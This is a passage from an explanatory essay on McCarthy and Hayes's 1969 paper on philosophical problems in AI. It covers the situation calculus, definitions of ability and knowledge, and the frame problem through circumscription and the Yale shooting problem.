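# McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 Paper "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence"

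## What McCarthy and Hayes set out to do

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked what a computer program would have to know about the world to act sensibly in it, and in what language a programmer could write that knowledge. McCarthy ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University in California, and Hayes was a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh. They chose formal logic as the language, and wanted a program that decides what to do by proving from the stated facts that a course of action will reach its goal.

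The paper is still read for the situation calculus and the frame problem. The situation calculus is a logical language for reasoning about actions and their results. On his website, McCarthy called this the basic paper on the subject. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Logicians worked on it for decades, philosophers turned it into a much wider problem, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers were testing language models on versions of it. Both ideas come after a long philosophical opening that explains why McCarthy and Hayes wanted a logical language for reasoning about actions.

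### The Advice Taker

The project goes back to a short paper that McCarthy gave at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. McCarthy wanted a program that could solve problems people find easy, whereas most AI programs of the time tackled things people find hard, such as chess and mathematical proofs. His example was a man sitting at his desk who wants to get to the airport and has a car in his garage. A user would tell the program the relevant facts, including what walking and driving accomplish, and the program would deduce that the man should walk to the car and then drive to the airport. McCarthy called the proposed program the Advice Taker because the user could improve its behavior by telling it things instead of rewriting it.

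"Deduce" has a technical sense here. First-order logic is a formal language with names for things, symbols for their properties and relations, and a few words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some", each with one fixed meaning. Suppose a library has a rule that every book with a red label stays in the building, and the atlas has a red label. In symbols, the rule is ∀x (RedLabel(x) → StaysIn(x)), which reads "for every x, if x has a red label, then x stays in", and the fact about the atlas is RedLabel(atlas). These two formulas are axioms, which are statements taken as given. StaysIn(atlas) follows from them because it must be true if both axioms are true. A deduction, or proof, is a chain of such steps, each allowed by a fixed rule. A computer can check every step from the shape of the formulas alone, without using the meaning of symbols such as RedLabel.

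In *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Erik Sandewall (2008), a Swedish researcher who took part in the early work on logic in AI, describes the 1958 paper as important because it was the first proposal to base AI on formal logic. He also considers it important as a plan for a program that keeps drawing conclusions from what it knows, including some about what to do next, instead of running only when queried.

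Before the Advice Taker paper, McCarthy had considered a scheme in which one finite automaton (a machine that steps between a limited number of internal states) stood for the brain and another for its surroundings. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled describing it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who urged him to write it up. McCarthy never did, because he saw no way to represent knowledge in the structure of an automaton and decided that the idea was bad. The Advice Taker paper contained the first set of ideas that he continued to believe in.

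The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the proposal on the spot. He thought the airport example was far too simple and expected a proper formalization of such a trip to be much longer and more complex. He also said that the proposal involved philosophical presuppositions, and McCarthy and Hayes describe their 1969 paper as partly an answer to that charge. Later experience has supported his objection about length and complexity. In the 2007 interview, McCarthy still considered the representation of common-sense knowledge at best partially solved.

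### How the two came to write together

Edinburgh was one of the few places in the 1960s with an established AI community. Hayes was a doctoral student there under Bernard Meltzer, whose Metamathematics Unit worked on automated reasoning. He told the story of the collaboration in a birthday tribute, part of Commonsense 2007's *A special event in honor of John McCarthy*. He had read the first of the Stanford laboratory's AI memos in an Edinburgh library and "had my mind blown". When McCarthy visited the following year, Hayes begged for a meeting and got thirty minutes. To save time, he had written his questions on a sheet of paper. After two questions, McCarthy snatched the sheet, read the rest in silence, and suggested that Hayes come to Stanford for a while. Hayes went a year later, with his family and not much money, and the paper eventually came out of the meetings that followed. He counts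 the co-authorship as one of McCarthy's several acts of generosity.

The joint paper replaced a preliminary version of the formalism that McCarthy had written in 1963. Sandewall recalls that most of the ideas circulated for years before they appeared in print. Edinburgh University Press published the paper in 1969 in *Machine Intelligence* 4, the proceedings of a 1968 workshop in Edinburgh. Meltzer and Donald Michie edited the volume. The paper is the last of its 26 chapters, in a part on the design of intelligent robots.

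The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency and Britain's Science Research Council funded the work. The US agency had supported McCarthy's project at Stanford since June 1963, according to Earnest (1973) in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*.

Readers who find the paper online can easily miss Hayes's Edinburgh affiliation, because the usual web text, reset in April 1996, gives only a Stanford address for both men. An older copy, a text file from the Stanford laboratory's computer dated September 1971, lists Hayes at the University of Edinburgh.

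### The presuppositions

McCarthy and Hayes in effect acknowledged that their work rested on philosophical presuppositions, and argued that anyone building a program that acts in the world must make some. Such a program has to interpret its inputs using a general picture of the world, and whoever designs that picture takes a position on what knowledge is and how one gets it. Although philosophers have failed to agree on such matters in 2,500 years, McCarthy and Hayes thought programmers could proceed, because the decision to write a program already commits them to enough philosophy to make most of the disputes irrelevant.

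McCarthy and Hayes listed eight commitments. These included the views that the physical world exists and already contains some intelligent machines, namely people; that information about the world comes in through the senses, and a machine can express it internally; and that common sense and science are both roughly right.

McCarthy and Hayes's most consequential choice of method was to use everything people already know to construct a program that knows things, and then to test the philosophy behind it by comparing the program's beliefs with their own observations. Descartes had instead tried to clear his mind of every belief and rebuild from "I think, therefore I am". McCarthy and Hayes likened their approach to the way mathematicians study a formal system from outside, with any tools that help. An engineer who can see a cup on the table need not refute the skeptic before asking whether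 a robot of a certain design would come to believe that the cup is there.

McCarthy and Hayes reject a theory of knowledge as too vague if no one could, even in principle, use it to build a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it.

This only partly answers Bar-Hillel. McCarthy and Hayes state their presuppositions openly and defend them as what a builder needs, but they offer no argument to someone who doubts them. In the final item on the list, they concede a good deal to Bar-Hillel's other complaint. They write that a programmer must begin by spelling out the everyday picture of the world, however naive, in enough detail for a computer to act on it, and that this alone is very difficult.

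### The bet on facts

McCarthy and Hayes needed some idea of what intelligence is before they could ask what an intelligent program should know. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine is intelligent if it can pass for a human in conversation. They accepted this as a sufficient condition but thought it a distracting target for research, because it leads builders to imitate superficial human traits, such as laziness and mistakes in arithmetic. They also thought it was vague to define intelligence as success on problems that require intelligence in humans.

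So McCarthy and Hayes define intelligence partly by what is inside the entity. An intelligent entity has an adequate model of the world, which covers mathematics and its own goals and mental processes as well as physical things. It is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information from outside when it needs to, and can carry out the tasks that its goals require and its body allows. Their sample questions include "What is 3 + 3?", "What does he want?" and whether the machine can figure out how to do something by itself or must get information from elsewhere.

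The definition assumes that a thinking thing holds facts and works on them, an assumption McCarthy and Hayes took from introspection. They considered building intelligent machines as "fact manipulators" the best bet both for creating artificial intelligence and for understanding natural intelligence. They admitted that introspection might mislead, so that people only think they use facts, and that some entities might behave intelligently without being organized this way. Despite the second possibility, they still preferred to build machines they could understand.

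Sandewall writes that between about 1970 and 1975, Marvin Minsky, Carl Hewitt and others argued against using logic in AI, partly on the ground that human intelligence does not work that way. Decades later, McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that he agreed people often reach conclusions by other means, but said they recognize a correct logical argument when they see one and can be persuaded that an argument of their own has a gap. This is a good defense of logic as a standard for checking conclusions, though it leaves open whether logic is a good way to reach them.

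### The epistemological and heuristic parts

McCarthy and Hayes could accept that gap because they had divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world in which the solution to a problem follows from the facts expressed. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do.

In chess, the representation is easy and all the difficulty lies in the search, because the rules fit on a page and, together with the position on the board, determine the best move. Planning the trip to the airport takes hardly any search once somebody has stated the right facts about desks, cars and driving, but stating them is hard. McCarthy and Hayes judged that AI research so far had mostly gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological one.

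McCarthy and Hayes described an imaginary "reasoning program", a successor to the Advice Taker. It has cameras, microphones or artificial arms, and it looks for a strategy, meaning a program-like combination of actions, that it can prove will solve its problem. When it finds one, it carries it out. Its information is adequate if the statement that a certain strategy will work follows logically from the sentences in its memory. They did not settle on an exact logic, but suggested one richer than first-order logic and left undecided whether to include operators for notions like necessity.

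The program may store pictures as arrays of dots, or scenes as lists of bodies with positions and shapes, but sentences have the dominant role. Every other data structure is accompanied by a description, in the logical language, of the information it holds about the world. The program's goals and its beliefs about how the world behaves are also sentences. The philosopher Aaron Sloman presented a reply to these claims in 1971 and recalled it in his tribute for Commonsense 2007. He accepted that logic is powerful and useful but denied that it suffices. He argued for also using "analogical" representations, in which relations between the parts of the representation stand for relations between the parts of the thing, as in a picture. McCarthy and Hayes already allowed pictures in the program, so the disagreement was about inference. Sloman wanted manipulating a picture to count as a way of drawing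 a valid conclusion, without needing a proof in sentences.

A reasoning program needs both parts of intelligence, adequate facts and enough skill to find a strategy and prove that it works. To isolate the facts, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a simpler machine called the Missouri program, after the state whose unofficial motto is "Show me". It does not look for strategies or proofs itself, but checks each step of a proof that an experimenter presents. Once it has accepted a proof that it ought to do something, it does it. If the experimenter can prove to the program that it should drive to the airport, the facts in its memory were sufficient, however bad a machine might be at finding the proof unaided. If no proof exists, a better search would not have helped. McCarthy and Hayes regarded their whole paper as a contribution to building the Missouri program.

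### Three kinds of adequacy

McCarthy and Hayes used the example of a gas to explain that the form facts should take depends on how they will be used. Physicists describe a gas as an enormous number of particles, each with a position, a velocity and a state of excitation, because they need that description to derive the general properties of gases. But nobody measures the position and velocity of even one molecule in a flask. People know the pressure and temperature of a particular sample, and the particle description is useless for writing down that knowledge.

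McCarthy and Hayes's best-known distinction is between metaphysical and epistemological adequacy. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts about the aspect of reality of interest. Two examples are a collection of particles with forces between them and a giant quantum-mechanical wave function. A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine if it can express in practice the facts that the person or machine actually has. Neither example is epistemologically adequate, because no one could use it in practice to record that John is at home, that dogs chase cats, or that John's telephone number is 321-7580.

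Ordinary language does much better, since it can express the facts that people tell each other in it, but it is not adequate for everything people know. Most people can recognize a friend's face but cannot say how they do it. This is a slight difficulty for a program whose knowledge is to consist mainly of sentences, so McCarthy and Hayes limited their aim to a formal language adequate for common-sense facts about causes, abilities and knowledge.

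McCarthy and Hayes proposed the last of the three notions, heuristic adequacy, only tentatively and said little more about it. A language is heuristically adequate if it can express the reasoning actually used in solving a problem. The definition does not mention speed, although the name suggests it.

Epistemological adequacy is the test that matters for the rest of the paper, and some of McCarthy's own earlier work fails it. In the late 1980s, McCarthy looked back on an early approach that dealt with ensembles of environments and called it epistemologically inadequate, because he could not see how to use it to state specific facts about the actual world. The automata he had once described to von Neumann fail for a similar reason, because nobody knows another person well enough to list that person's internal states. McCarthy and Hayes still used automata for the narrower task of working out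 what it means to say that somebody *can* do something.

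## How the paper formalizes ability, action and knowledge

A program that plans its own actions has to work out what it can do, so McCarthy and Hayes began by defining "can". Their definition applies to a simple world made of finite automata that send each other signals. At each tick of a clock, an automaton moves to a new state that depends on its old state and the signals it receives, and its state determines the signals it sends. The system is deterministic, so anyone who knows the starting states can compute everything that will happen in it. In a model of a room, each person might be one automaton and the surroundings one or more others.

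### What an automaton can do

McCarthy and Hayes determine what one automaton can do by disconnecting the lines that carry its signals to the others and treating those lines as free inputs. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually lead to a state in which the condition holds. The signals it would actually have sent do not matter.

McCarthy and Hayes give an example with three automata. Their states are whole numbers, and all three start at 0.

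- Automaton 1 adds 1 to its state at every tick. It sends automaton 2 the signal 2 when its own state is 0, and the signal 1 otherwise.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 stays at 0 if it is at 0, and counts upward otherwise. It sends 0 when its state is 0, and 1 otherwise.

At the start, automaton 1 sends 2 and automaton 3 sends 0, so automaton 2 moves from state 0 to state 2. After that it receives 1 at every tick and moves to 3, 4 and so on, without ever being in state 1. If we cut the line from automaton 1 and send a 1 in its place at the start, automaton 2 enters state 1. Automaton 1 can therefore put automaton 2 in state 1, although it never will. If we cut the line from automaton 3 instead, automaton 1 still sends 2 at the start. Automaton 2 goes to state 2 or higher and can never return to a lower state,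 so automaton 3 cannot put it in state 1.

McCarthy and Hayes claim that a program deciding what to do needs roughly this sense of "can". The program does not know what it will do until it has finished deciding, so it may reasonably treat every sequence of its own outputs as possible.

The definition is harder to state if signals also arrive from outside the system. It could require a single sequence of outputs that reaches the goal whatever the outside signals are. Or it could let the outputs depend on what the automaton receives, so that the automaton can reach the goal if some automaton in its place would. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which was better. Under either definition, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it.

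### Causes, counterfactuals and free will

The paper uses the same cut to define cause. An automaton caused a condition if changing its output would have prevented that condition. In the example, automaton 1 caused automaton 2 to be in state 2 after one tick, because a different signal would have put automaton 2 in a different state.

It also gives a meaning to some counterfactual sentences, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. To interpret "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit," we start from the state of the world yesterday, cut the lines where the nerves leave the speaker's head, and put in the signals for striking the match. Whether the match lights then has a definite answer, which depends on such things as whether it was wet. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to use sentences like this to learn from its mistakes, by working out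 that a different action would have succeeded.

McCarthy and Hayes included free will in their list of presuppositions. They thought an intelligent program must be able to show that it has alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine. Automaton 1 meets the first half of this requirement because it has an alternative that it will never take. In an essay on free will for robots, McCarthy (2000) summed up the idea as "I can, but I won't", a phrase he credited to four-year-old Sarah McCarthy. His view is a form of compatibilism, the position that an action can be free even if a deterministic process led to it.

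McCarthy also separated having choices from knowing that one has them. A chess program has a little free will, because it lists the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score. A human player can also think about the whole set of moves, notice that a position leaves few good ones, and try to limit the opponent's options in the same way. Two years later, in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) divided a decision into two stages. The agent first uses a non-deterministic theory to generate its options, and a deterministic mechanism then chooses among them. He attributed the sensation of free will to the agent's ability to observe the point between these stages, when it has options but has not yet chosen.

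This is a good account of what a planning program needs. It will not satisfy people who think freedom requires the same past to allow two different actions, because the cut simply stipulates a different output for the automaton. McCarthy did not try to persuade them, and he left credit and blame aside.

### Where to make the cut

An obvious objection is that what a person can do depends on where we cut him off from the world. If we cut at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where the nerves reach the muscles, his muscles are too weak for that jump, but he can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned to. To get closer to ordinary speech, McCarthy and Hayes imagined an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, where the person's knowledge is. With a cut there, he cannot dial the President's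 secret telephone number, because he does not know it. Even this cut does not explain "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings."

McCarthy and Hayes replied that nobody should look for a single best sense of "can". People use all of these senses, sometimes two in one sentence. If one kept narrowing the notion, "can" would apply only to what a person actually does, and the word would be useless.

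The answers also depend on how one divides the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a group of people, while the other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, so the two may disagree about who can do what and what caused what. The Martian who sees people can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but keep interacting with their bodies.

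A counting argument supports the story. Suppose an automaton has 12 states, and each is written in one cell of a grid with three rows and four columns. The row can serve as the state of one smaller automaton and the column as the state of another, so each way of filling the grid splits the original into two parts. A split is good if the parts need to exchange only a few different signals. There are far fewer systems of this kind than automata of the same size, so most automata have no good split, and one that has a good split is very unlikely to have another that is really different. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has an objective, and usually preferred, status.

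The counting argument is a sketch rather than a proof, because McCarthy and Hayes thought the count was not worth working out in detail. It also treats the world as if it were picked at random from all possible automata. The real world has structure at many scales, so dividing a crowd into households or a person into organs may be as good as dividing the room into people.

McCarthy returned to counterfactuals thirty years later with Tom Costello, in *Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy 1999). They valued counterfactuals because they let a program learn from experiences it did not quite have. For example, a driver who believes he would have hit another car head-on if one had come over the hill will overtake more carefully next time. The simplest counterfactuals change one component of the situation and keep the others fixed, like changing one coordinate of a point on a graph.

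In the published discussion of Costello and McCarthy's *Useful Counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl compared their approach with his own structural causal models, which contain a function for each mechanism in the situation. In his example, a firing squad shoots a prisoner, and the sentence to evaluate is "if rifleman-1 had not shot, the prisoner would still be dead". One infers from the death that the captain gave the order, changes the mechanism that made this rifleman obey, and works out what happens next. Pearl agreed that any such method must keep something fixed, but objected that Costello and McCarthy had not explained how to choose what to keep fixed. He kept the other mechanisms fixed. Costello and McCarthy replied that the two approaches differed mainly in subject matter and presentation. They conceded that their theorem connecting the two did not explain where their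 coordinates or Pearl's mechanisms come from, so the disagreement between the Martians was still unresolved.

The firing squad is also a problem for the 1969 definition of cause. If two riflemen fired and either shot was enough to kill, changing one man's output would not have prevented the death, so by that definition neither man caused it.

### Situations, fluents and results

Automata are useful for defining "can", but they are not epistemologically adequate. A person's internal states are unknown, and because he can pick up anything in the room, the model would also need a signal line from him to every object. To state facts about actual people and things, McCarthy and Hayes turned to logic and built the situation calculus.

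A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program has only some facts about a situation and deduces others from them. Situations can also be hypothetical. If someone offers Mr. Smith $250 for his car, he can think about the situation in which he accepts. Much about it is undetermined, including his state of mind after the sale, but he knows enough to refuse.

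A fluent is a function of situations. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and time(s) is the time in situation s. Two situations can have the same time, which matters to a planner comparing the outcomes of different actions. Another symbol, F, says that something will be true later. With it, one can write that a person who is outside in the rain will get wet:

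raining(x, s) ∧ at(p, x, s) ∧ outside(p, s) → F(wet(p), s)

For actions, the central function is result(p, σ, s). Its value is the situation that results when person p carries out the action or strategy σ, starting in situation s. Here is the rule for opening a safe with a key:

at(p, sf, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, sf) → open(sf, result(p, opens(sf, k), s))

If p is at the safe sf and has a key k that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with k. The function result returns a situation, so one can apply it repeatedly to describe a sequence of actions and reason about a whole plan before carrying it out.

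McCarthy and Hayes admitted that their result function is an approximation. A peaceful man asked how he would feel if he challenged someone to a duel may say that it depends on what made him do it. He would feel one way if the words had popped out as though someone else controlled his voice, and another if a drug had made him belligerent. The action alone does not determine the resulting situation, so the function has a definite value only within some representation of the world. They called this a blemish and hoped somebody would find a better device.

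Nobody has replaced the paper's situation calculus, though most current work uses a version by the logician Raymond Reiter. His version writes do(a, s) for the result of action a in situation s and adds Poss(a, s) to say that a is possible in s, as in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026).

Researchers now also use the situation calculus to analyze causation. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) point out that structural causal models have no quantifiers or reasoning about time, and do not distinguish actions from effects. To test whether the opening part of a history of actions caused an outcome, they remove that part, along with any later action that has become impossible, and check whether the outcome still occurs. For example, if a robot picks up a fragile object, drops it, and then handles something else, the first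 two actions are the cause of the breakage because the object does not break without them. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) deals with causes where quantities also change continuously between actions.

### Proving that a strategy works

Plans often need loops and tests as well as a fixed list of actions. McCarthy and Hayes wrote strategies as small programs in the style of ALGOL, a programming language of the time. In their example, John wants to walk home from his office. He faces south, sets a counter to 0, and walks, adding 1 after each block, until the counter reaches 17. He then turns right and walks block by block until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street".

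To reason about this program, they replaced each action α with the assignment s := result(p, α, s), which updates the variable s to represent the new state of the world. A computer carrying out the strategy can keep the counter in its memory, but it can change s only by acting in the world. Reading the street sign also requires an act of observation.

Zohar Manna showed in 1968 how to turn a program into a sentence of first-order logic whose proof guarantees that the program stops with the desired condition true. For John's walk, the method uses one predicate, q₁(n, s), for the points where he has walked n blocks south, and another, q₂(s), for the points where he checks a street sign. The method then assumes that he starts at his office and never finishes at home, either because he walks forever or stops in the wrong place. If this assumption contradicts the facts about walking and the streets,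 the strategy works.

Those facts include the layout of the streets, the location of John's home and office, the words on the sign, and the effect of each action. Proving that the 17-block loop ends also requires a principle of induction. Proving that the final loop ends requires the further fact that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks to the right. This fact has nothing to do with John's ability to walk, but without it he might walk forever. McCarthy and Hayes thought that expressing it might require second-order logic, in which one can make statements about all properties as well as about all things.

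Loops were one of the paper's advances over McCarthy's formalism of 1963. Later researchers built programming languages on the situation calculus, including Golog and ConGolog. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses the calculus and ConGolog as the formal basis for having language models simplify planning problems.

### Knowing the combination

By the automaton definition, anyone standing at a combination safe can open it, because some sequence of hand movements would work. But people would ordinarily say that someone who does not know the combination cannot open the safe. The question of what a person must know to carry out an action became known as the knowledge-precondition problem.

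McCarthy and Hayes saw two reasons why the rule for the key cannot simply be copied by requiring that p "has" the combination. First, anyone who turns the dial in accordance with the combination opens the safe, and he does not need to have anything to do so. Second, a key can be in one person's pocket and not in another's, but if the combination is 34125, it is unclear what it would mean to have that number.

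So they wrote combination(sf) for the safe's combination and stated a rule without any mention of knowledge, where csafe(sf) means that sf is a combination safe:

at(p, sf, s) ∧ csafe(sf) → open(sf, result(p, opens2(sf, combination(sf)), s))

This is true, but useless to someone who does not know what number combination(sf) is. They therefore called a strategy feasible only if the person has the knowledge and abilities to carry it out, and introduced idea-of-combination(p, sf, s), meaning p's idea of the combination in situation s. Dialing his own idea of the combination is feasible for p. To say that he knows the combination, one writes

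idea-of-combination(p, sf, s) = combination(sf)

It follows that the safe will open. If p thinks the combination is 34111, he can still dial that number, but there is no proof that the safe will open.

The device preserves referential transparency, the convenient property of ordinary logic that lets us replace any expression with an equal one. But it requires a separate function for each kind of thing a person might know, such as combinations or telephone numbers. A single function, idea-of, would be more natural but would lead to false conclusions. Suppose idea-of(p, 34125) = 34125 means that p understands the number 34125. Since combination(sf) = 34125, we could substitute combination(sf) for the number and conclude that p knows the combination and can open the safe, merely because p understands the number.

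McCarthy and Hayes compared this with an old puzzle in logic. George IV wondered whether Walter Scott was the author of the Waverley novels. Scott was the author, but the king did not wonder whether Scott was Scott. McCarthy and Hayes expected that a program would eventually need a language that restricts replacing one term with another that refers to the same thing, because the program must reason about which strategies are feasible for it. In 1979, McCarthy worked out a fuller account that treats the concept of a thing as an object separate from the thing itself.

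McCarthy and Hayes suggested three things it might mean to say that a computer program "can" achieve a goal, even after we settle what the program knows. The weakest is that some subprogram would achieve the goal, whether or not the program knows about it. A stricter meaning also requires the information in memory to imply that the subprogram works, by a proof the program is able to check. The strictest requires the program's usual problem-solving method to find the subprogram. The second meaning suits the Missouri program, which relies on someone else to find the proof.

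### Situations a person cannot tell apart

Near the end of the paper, McCarthy and Hayes offered a different treatment of knowledge, based on the logic that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had published in 1962. In Hintikka's account, a person knows something if it is true in every possible world compatible with what he knows. They used situations as the possible worlds and introduced a relation called shrug. The formula shrug(p, s₁, s₂) means that if p is in situation s₂, then for all he knows he might be in s₁. So p knows a proposition q in situation s if q is true in every situation that he might be in for all he knows:

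∀t (shrug(p, t, s) → q(t))

McCarthy and Hayes gave two axioms for which situations are possible for all a person p knows. The first is that every situation is compatible with what p knows in it, so anything he knows is true. The second is that the relation is transitive, meaning that if situation r is possible for all he knows in t, and t is possible for all he knows in s, then r is possible for all he knows in s. It follows that if he knows something, he knows that he knows it.

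Shrug can also handle the safe if the combination can differ between situations. A person knows the combination if the same number is the combination in every situation he might be in. If it is 34125 in some of them and 34111 in others, he does not know it. This approach needs no special function for his idea of the combination. McCarthy and Hayes did not take this step. They worked out the translation only for Hintikka's logic of whole propositions, and found that adding "every" and "some" made it clumsy.

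They also could not think of plausible axioms relating shrug to time, so they had no general account of how a person's knowledge changes as he acts. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque supplied one in 1993. In their theory, an ordinary action replaces each situation the person might be in with the one that the action would produce. An action that gathers information, such as reading a sign, also rules out the situations in which he would have seen something else. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) cites their paper in a study of actions that create obligations. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) adds an operator for stating everything an agent knows, so one can also prove what the agent does not know.

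McCarthy and Hayes noted that no one had yet managed to formalize knowing how to do something, which seemed related to their concept of "can". Logics of knowing how now exist, and *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) develops one for groups of agents.

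## The frame problem in logic and how it was solved

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove that a person can start a conversation by looking up a telephone number and dialing it. In their example, p has a telephone and a phone book, and q is at home and listed in the book. After p looks up q's number, p's idea of it is correct. If p has a telephone and dials the number of someone who is at home, the two will be in conversation.

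The conclusion seems obvious, but it does not follow. The rule for dialing applies to the situation after the lookup, and the facts about p's telephone and q's whereabouts concern the situation before it. McCarthy and Hayes had the formula has(p, Telephone, s₀), but needed this one:

has(p, Telephone, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s₀))

The axioms do not rule out the possibility that p's telephone vanishes or q leaves the house while p is looking up q's number. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the rule for lookups that p still has whatever p had before, and that q is still wherever q was. This works, but they called the extra hypotheses "quite ad hoc".

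### Counting the frame axioms

A formula of this kind, called a frame axiom, means that a given action does not change a given fluent. McCarthy and Hayes noted that n actions and m fluents might require mn frame axioms, so 20 actions and 50 fluents could require 1,000. The real number is a little lower because each action does change something. But Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give a count twice as high, because they include separate axioms for true fluents staying true and false fluents staying false. They point out that making linguini, walking the dog and electing a new prime minister of Canada all leave an object's color unchanged, and each of these actions needs its own axiom.

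The programmer cannot derive these axioms from the ones that describe what actions do. For example, the axiom "Painting a brick blue makes it blue" is compatible with the brick also moving across the room.

### The remedies of 1969

The word "frame" comes from one of the solutions that McCarthy and Hayes proposed. They suggested attaching fluents to a "frame", similar to the list of current values of all the variables in a computer program. One would describe an action by giving the fluents it changes and presume the rest unchanged. Assignment in a programming language already works this way, since x := 5 changes only x. So if p goes to y, one could write location(p) := y, and nothing else in the frame would change.

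Grouping fluents works only if they are as independent as variables in a program. Hayes used toy bricks as an example in 1973. Colors can easily be put in one group and positions in another, so that moving a brick does not change any colors. But the positions of all the bricks are in the same group. If brick B is on brick A, moving A also moves B, but not a brick across the table. No fixed grouping captures this, because it depends on how the bricks are stacked at the time. McCarthy and Hayes had seen that components of a situation may be independent in some circumstances and dependent in others, but did not pursue the idea.

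Another proposal drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of hypothetical reasoning. After an action, the program would carry over every fluent that held before, add the action's effects, and remove any contradictions. If someone moves a cup from the table to the shelf, the program at first lists the cup in both places and then has to drop one of them. The fluents it drops are the ones that the action changed. McCarthy and Hayes did not investigate the details. Choosing what to drop is hard when a contradiction can be removed in several ways, and this difficulty came back in the 1980s.

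McCarthy and Hayes also tentatively proposed a "normally" operator. If something is normally true and is consistent with everything established so far, the program may conclude that it is probably true. They introduced the operator for a different problem but thought it might handle many of the cases that called for frames.

### The qualification problem

That different problem also arises from the telephone. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways in which the call could fail:

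- The page with q's number may be missing.
- p may be blind.
- Someone may have inked out the number.
- The telephone company may have printed it wrongly.
- q may have got the telephone only recently.
- The telephone system may be out of order.
- q may suddenly be incapacitated.

One could add a condition to the rule for each of these, but there are always more to think of. This is the qualification problem, which, unlike the frame problem, concerns what has to be true for an action to work. A later survey dates the first discussion of the problem to 1977, but McCarthy and Hayes stated it clearly in their telephone list in 1969. Sandewall had also met it in 1967, when he designed an "unless" operator for exceptional circumstances such as "the ceiling is falling down".

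### STRIPS

Around 1970, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at SRI, a research institute in California, built STRIPS, a program that planned actions for a robot named Shakey. STRIPS stored a model of the robot's surroundings, and each action came with a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For moving brick A from the table onto brick B, the program might delete "A is on the table" and "B has nothing on it", and add "A is on B". Any fact on neither list stayed in the model, so the programmer didn't have to write frame axioms.

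As Sandewall notes, STRIPS did this outside formal logic. Its method gives the right answer if the lists are right, but it provides no logical reason to believe that A is still red. Logicians therefore took up the challenge of doing in logic what STRIPS did by editing a database. In 1971, Sandewall proposed a rule that an object keeps a property unless one can prove that the property ends. He thought this improved on STRIPS because a program could deduce that one property ends from the fact that another does. For example, if x stops being alive, x also stops being a friend of y.

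### Why ordinary logic cannot hold a default

The most natural fix is a single general rule that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this the common sense law of inertia. First-order logic cannot express the rule because the logic is monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never removes a conclusion. With a default rule, we conclude that moving a red brick leaves it red, but withdraw that conclusion on learning that somebody moved it into a pot of paint.

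The frame axiom could list the paint pot as an exception, but then the program would have to prove that there was no paint pot before it could conclude anything, and each new exception would require rewriting the axiom. Defaults need non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can force a program to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Some logicians doubted that this made sense. Sandewall recalls that Ivan Kramosil argued in 1975 that non-monotonic formalisms could not have a meaningful semantics, and that later work proved him wrong.

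McCarthy's method was circumscription, which he first published in 1977. It assumes that a chosen predicate holds of as few things as the axioms allow. One of his examples was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in one boat. The puzzle makes sense only if we assume that there is no bridge and no hole in the boat, although its wording does not rule these out.

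McCarthy later applied it to the frame problem through a predicate Ab, for "abnormal". Ab(f, a, s) means that something about doing a in situation s stops f from staying true. One axiom then replaces all the frame axioms for facts that stay true:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

If f holds and is not abnormal, it still holds after the action. Circumscribing Ab supplies the missing premise by assuming that nothing is abnormal unless it has to be.

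Logicians use models to make "as few things as the axioms allow" precise. A model is a complete way things could be in which all the axioms are true. A model is minimal if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. A statement follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal model.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this proposal in 1986 on a very small story. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person. Common sense expects a death. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale University, used four axioms:

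1. The person is alive in the first situation.
2. The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
3. If the gun is loaded, the person is dead after the shot, and being alive is abnormal with respect to shooting.
4. A fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event stays true after it.

None of the axioms mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun ought to stay loaded. But the axioms have two minimal models.

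| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
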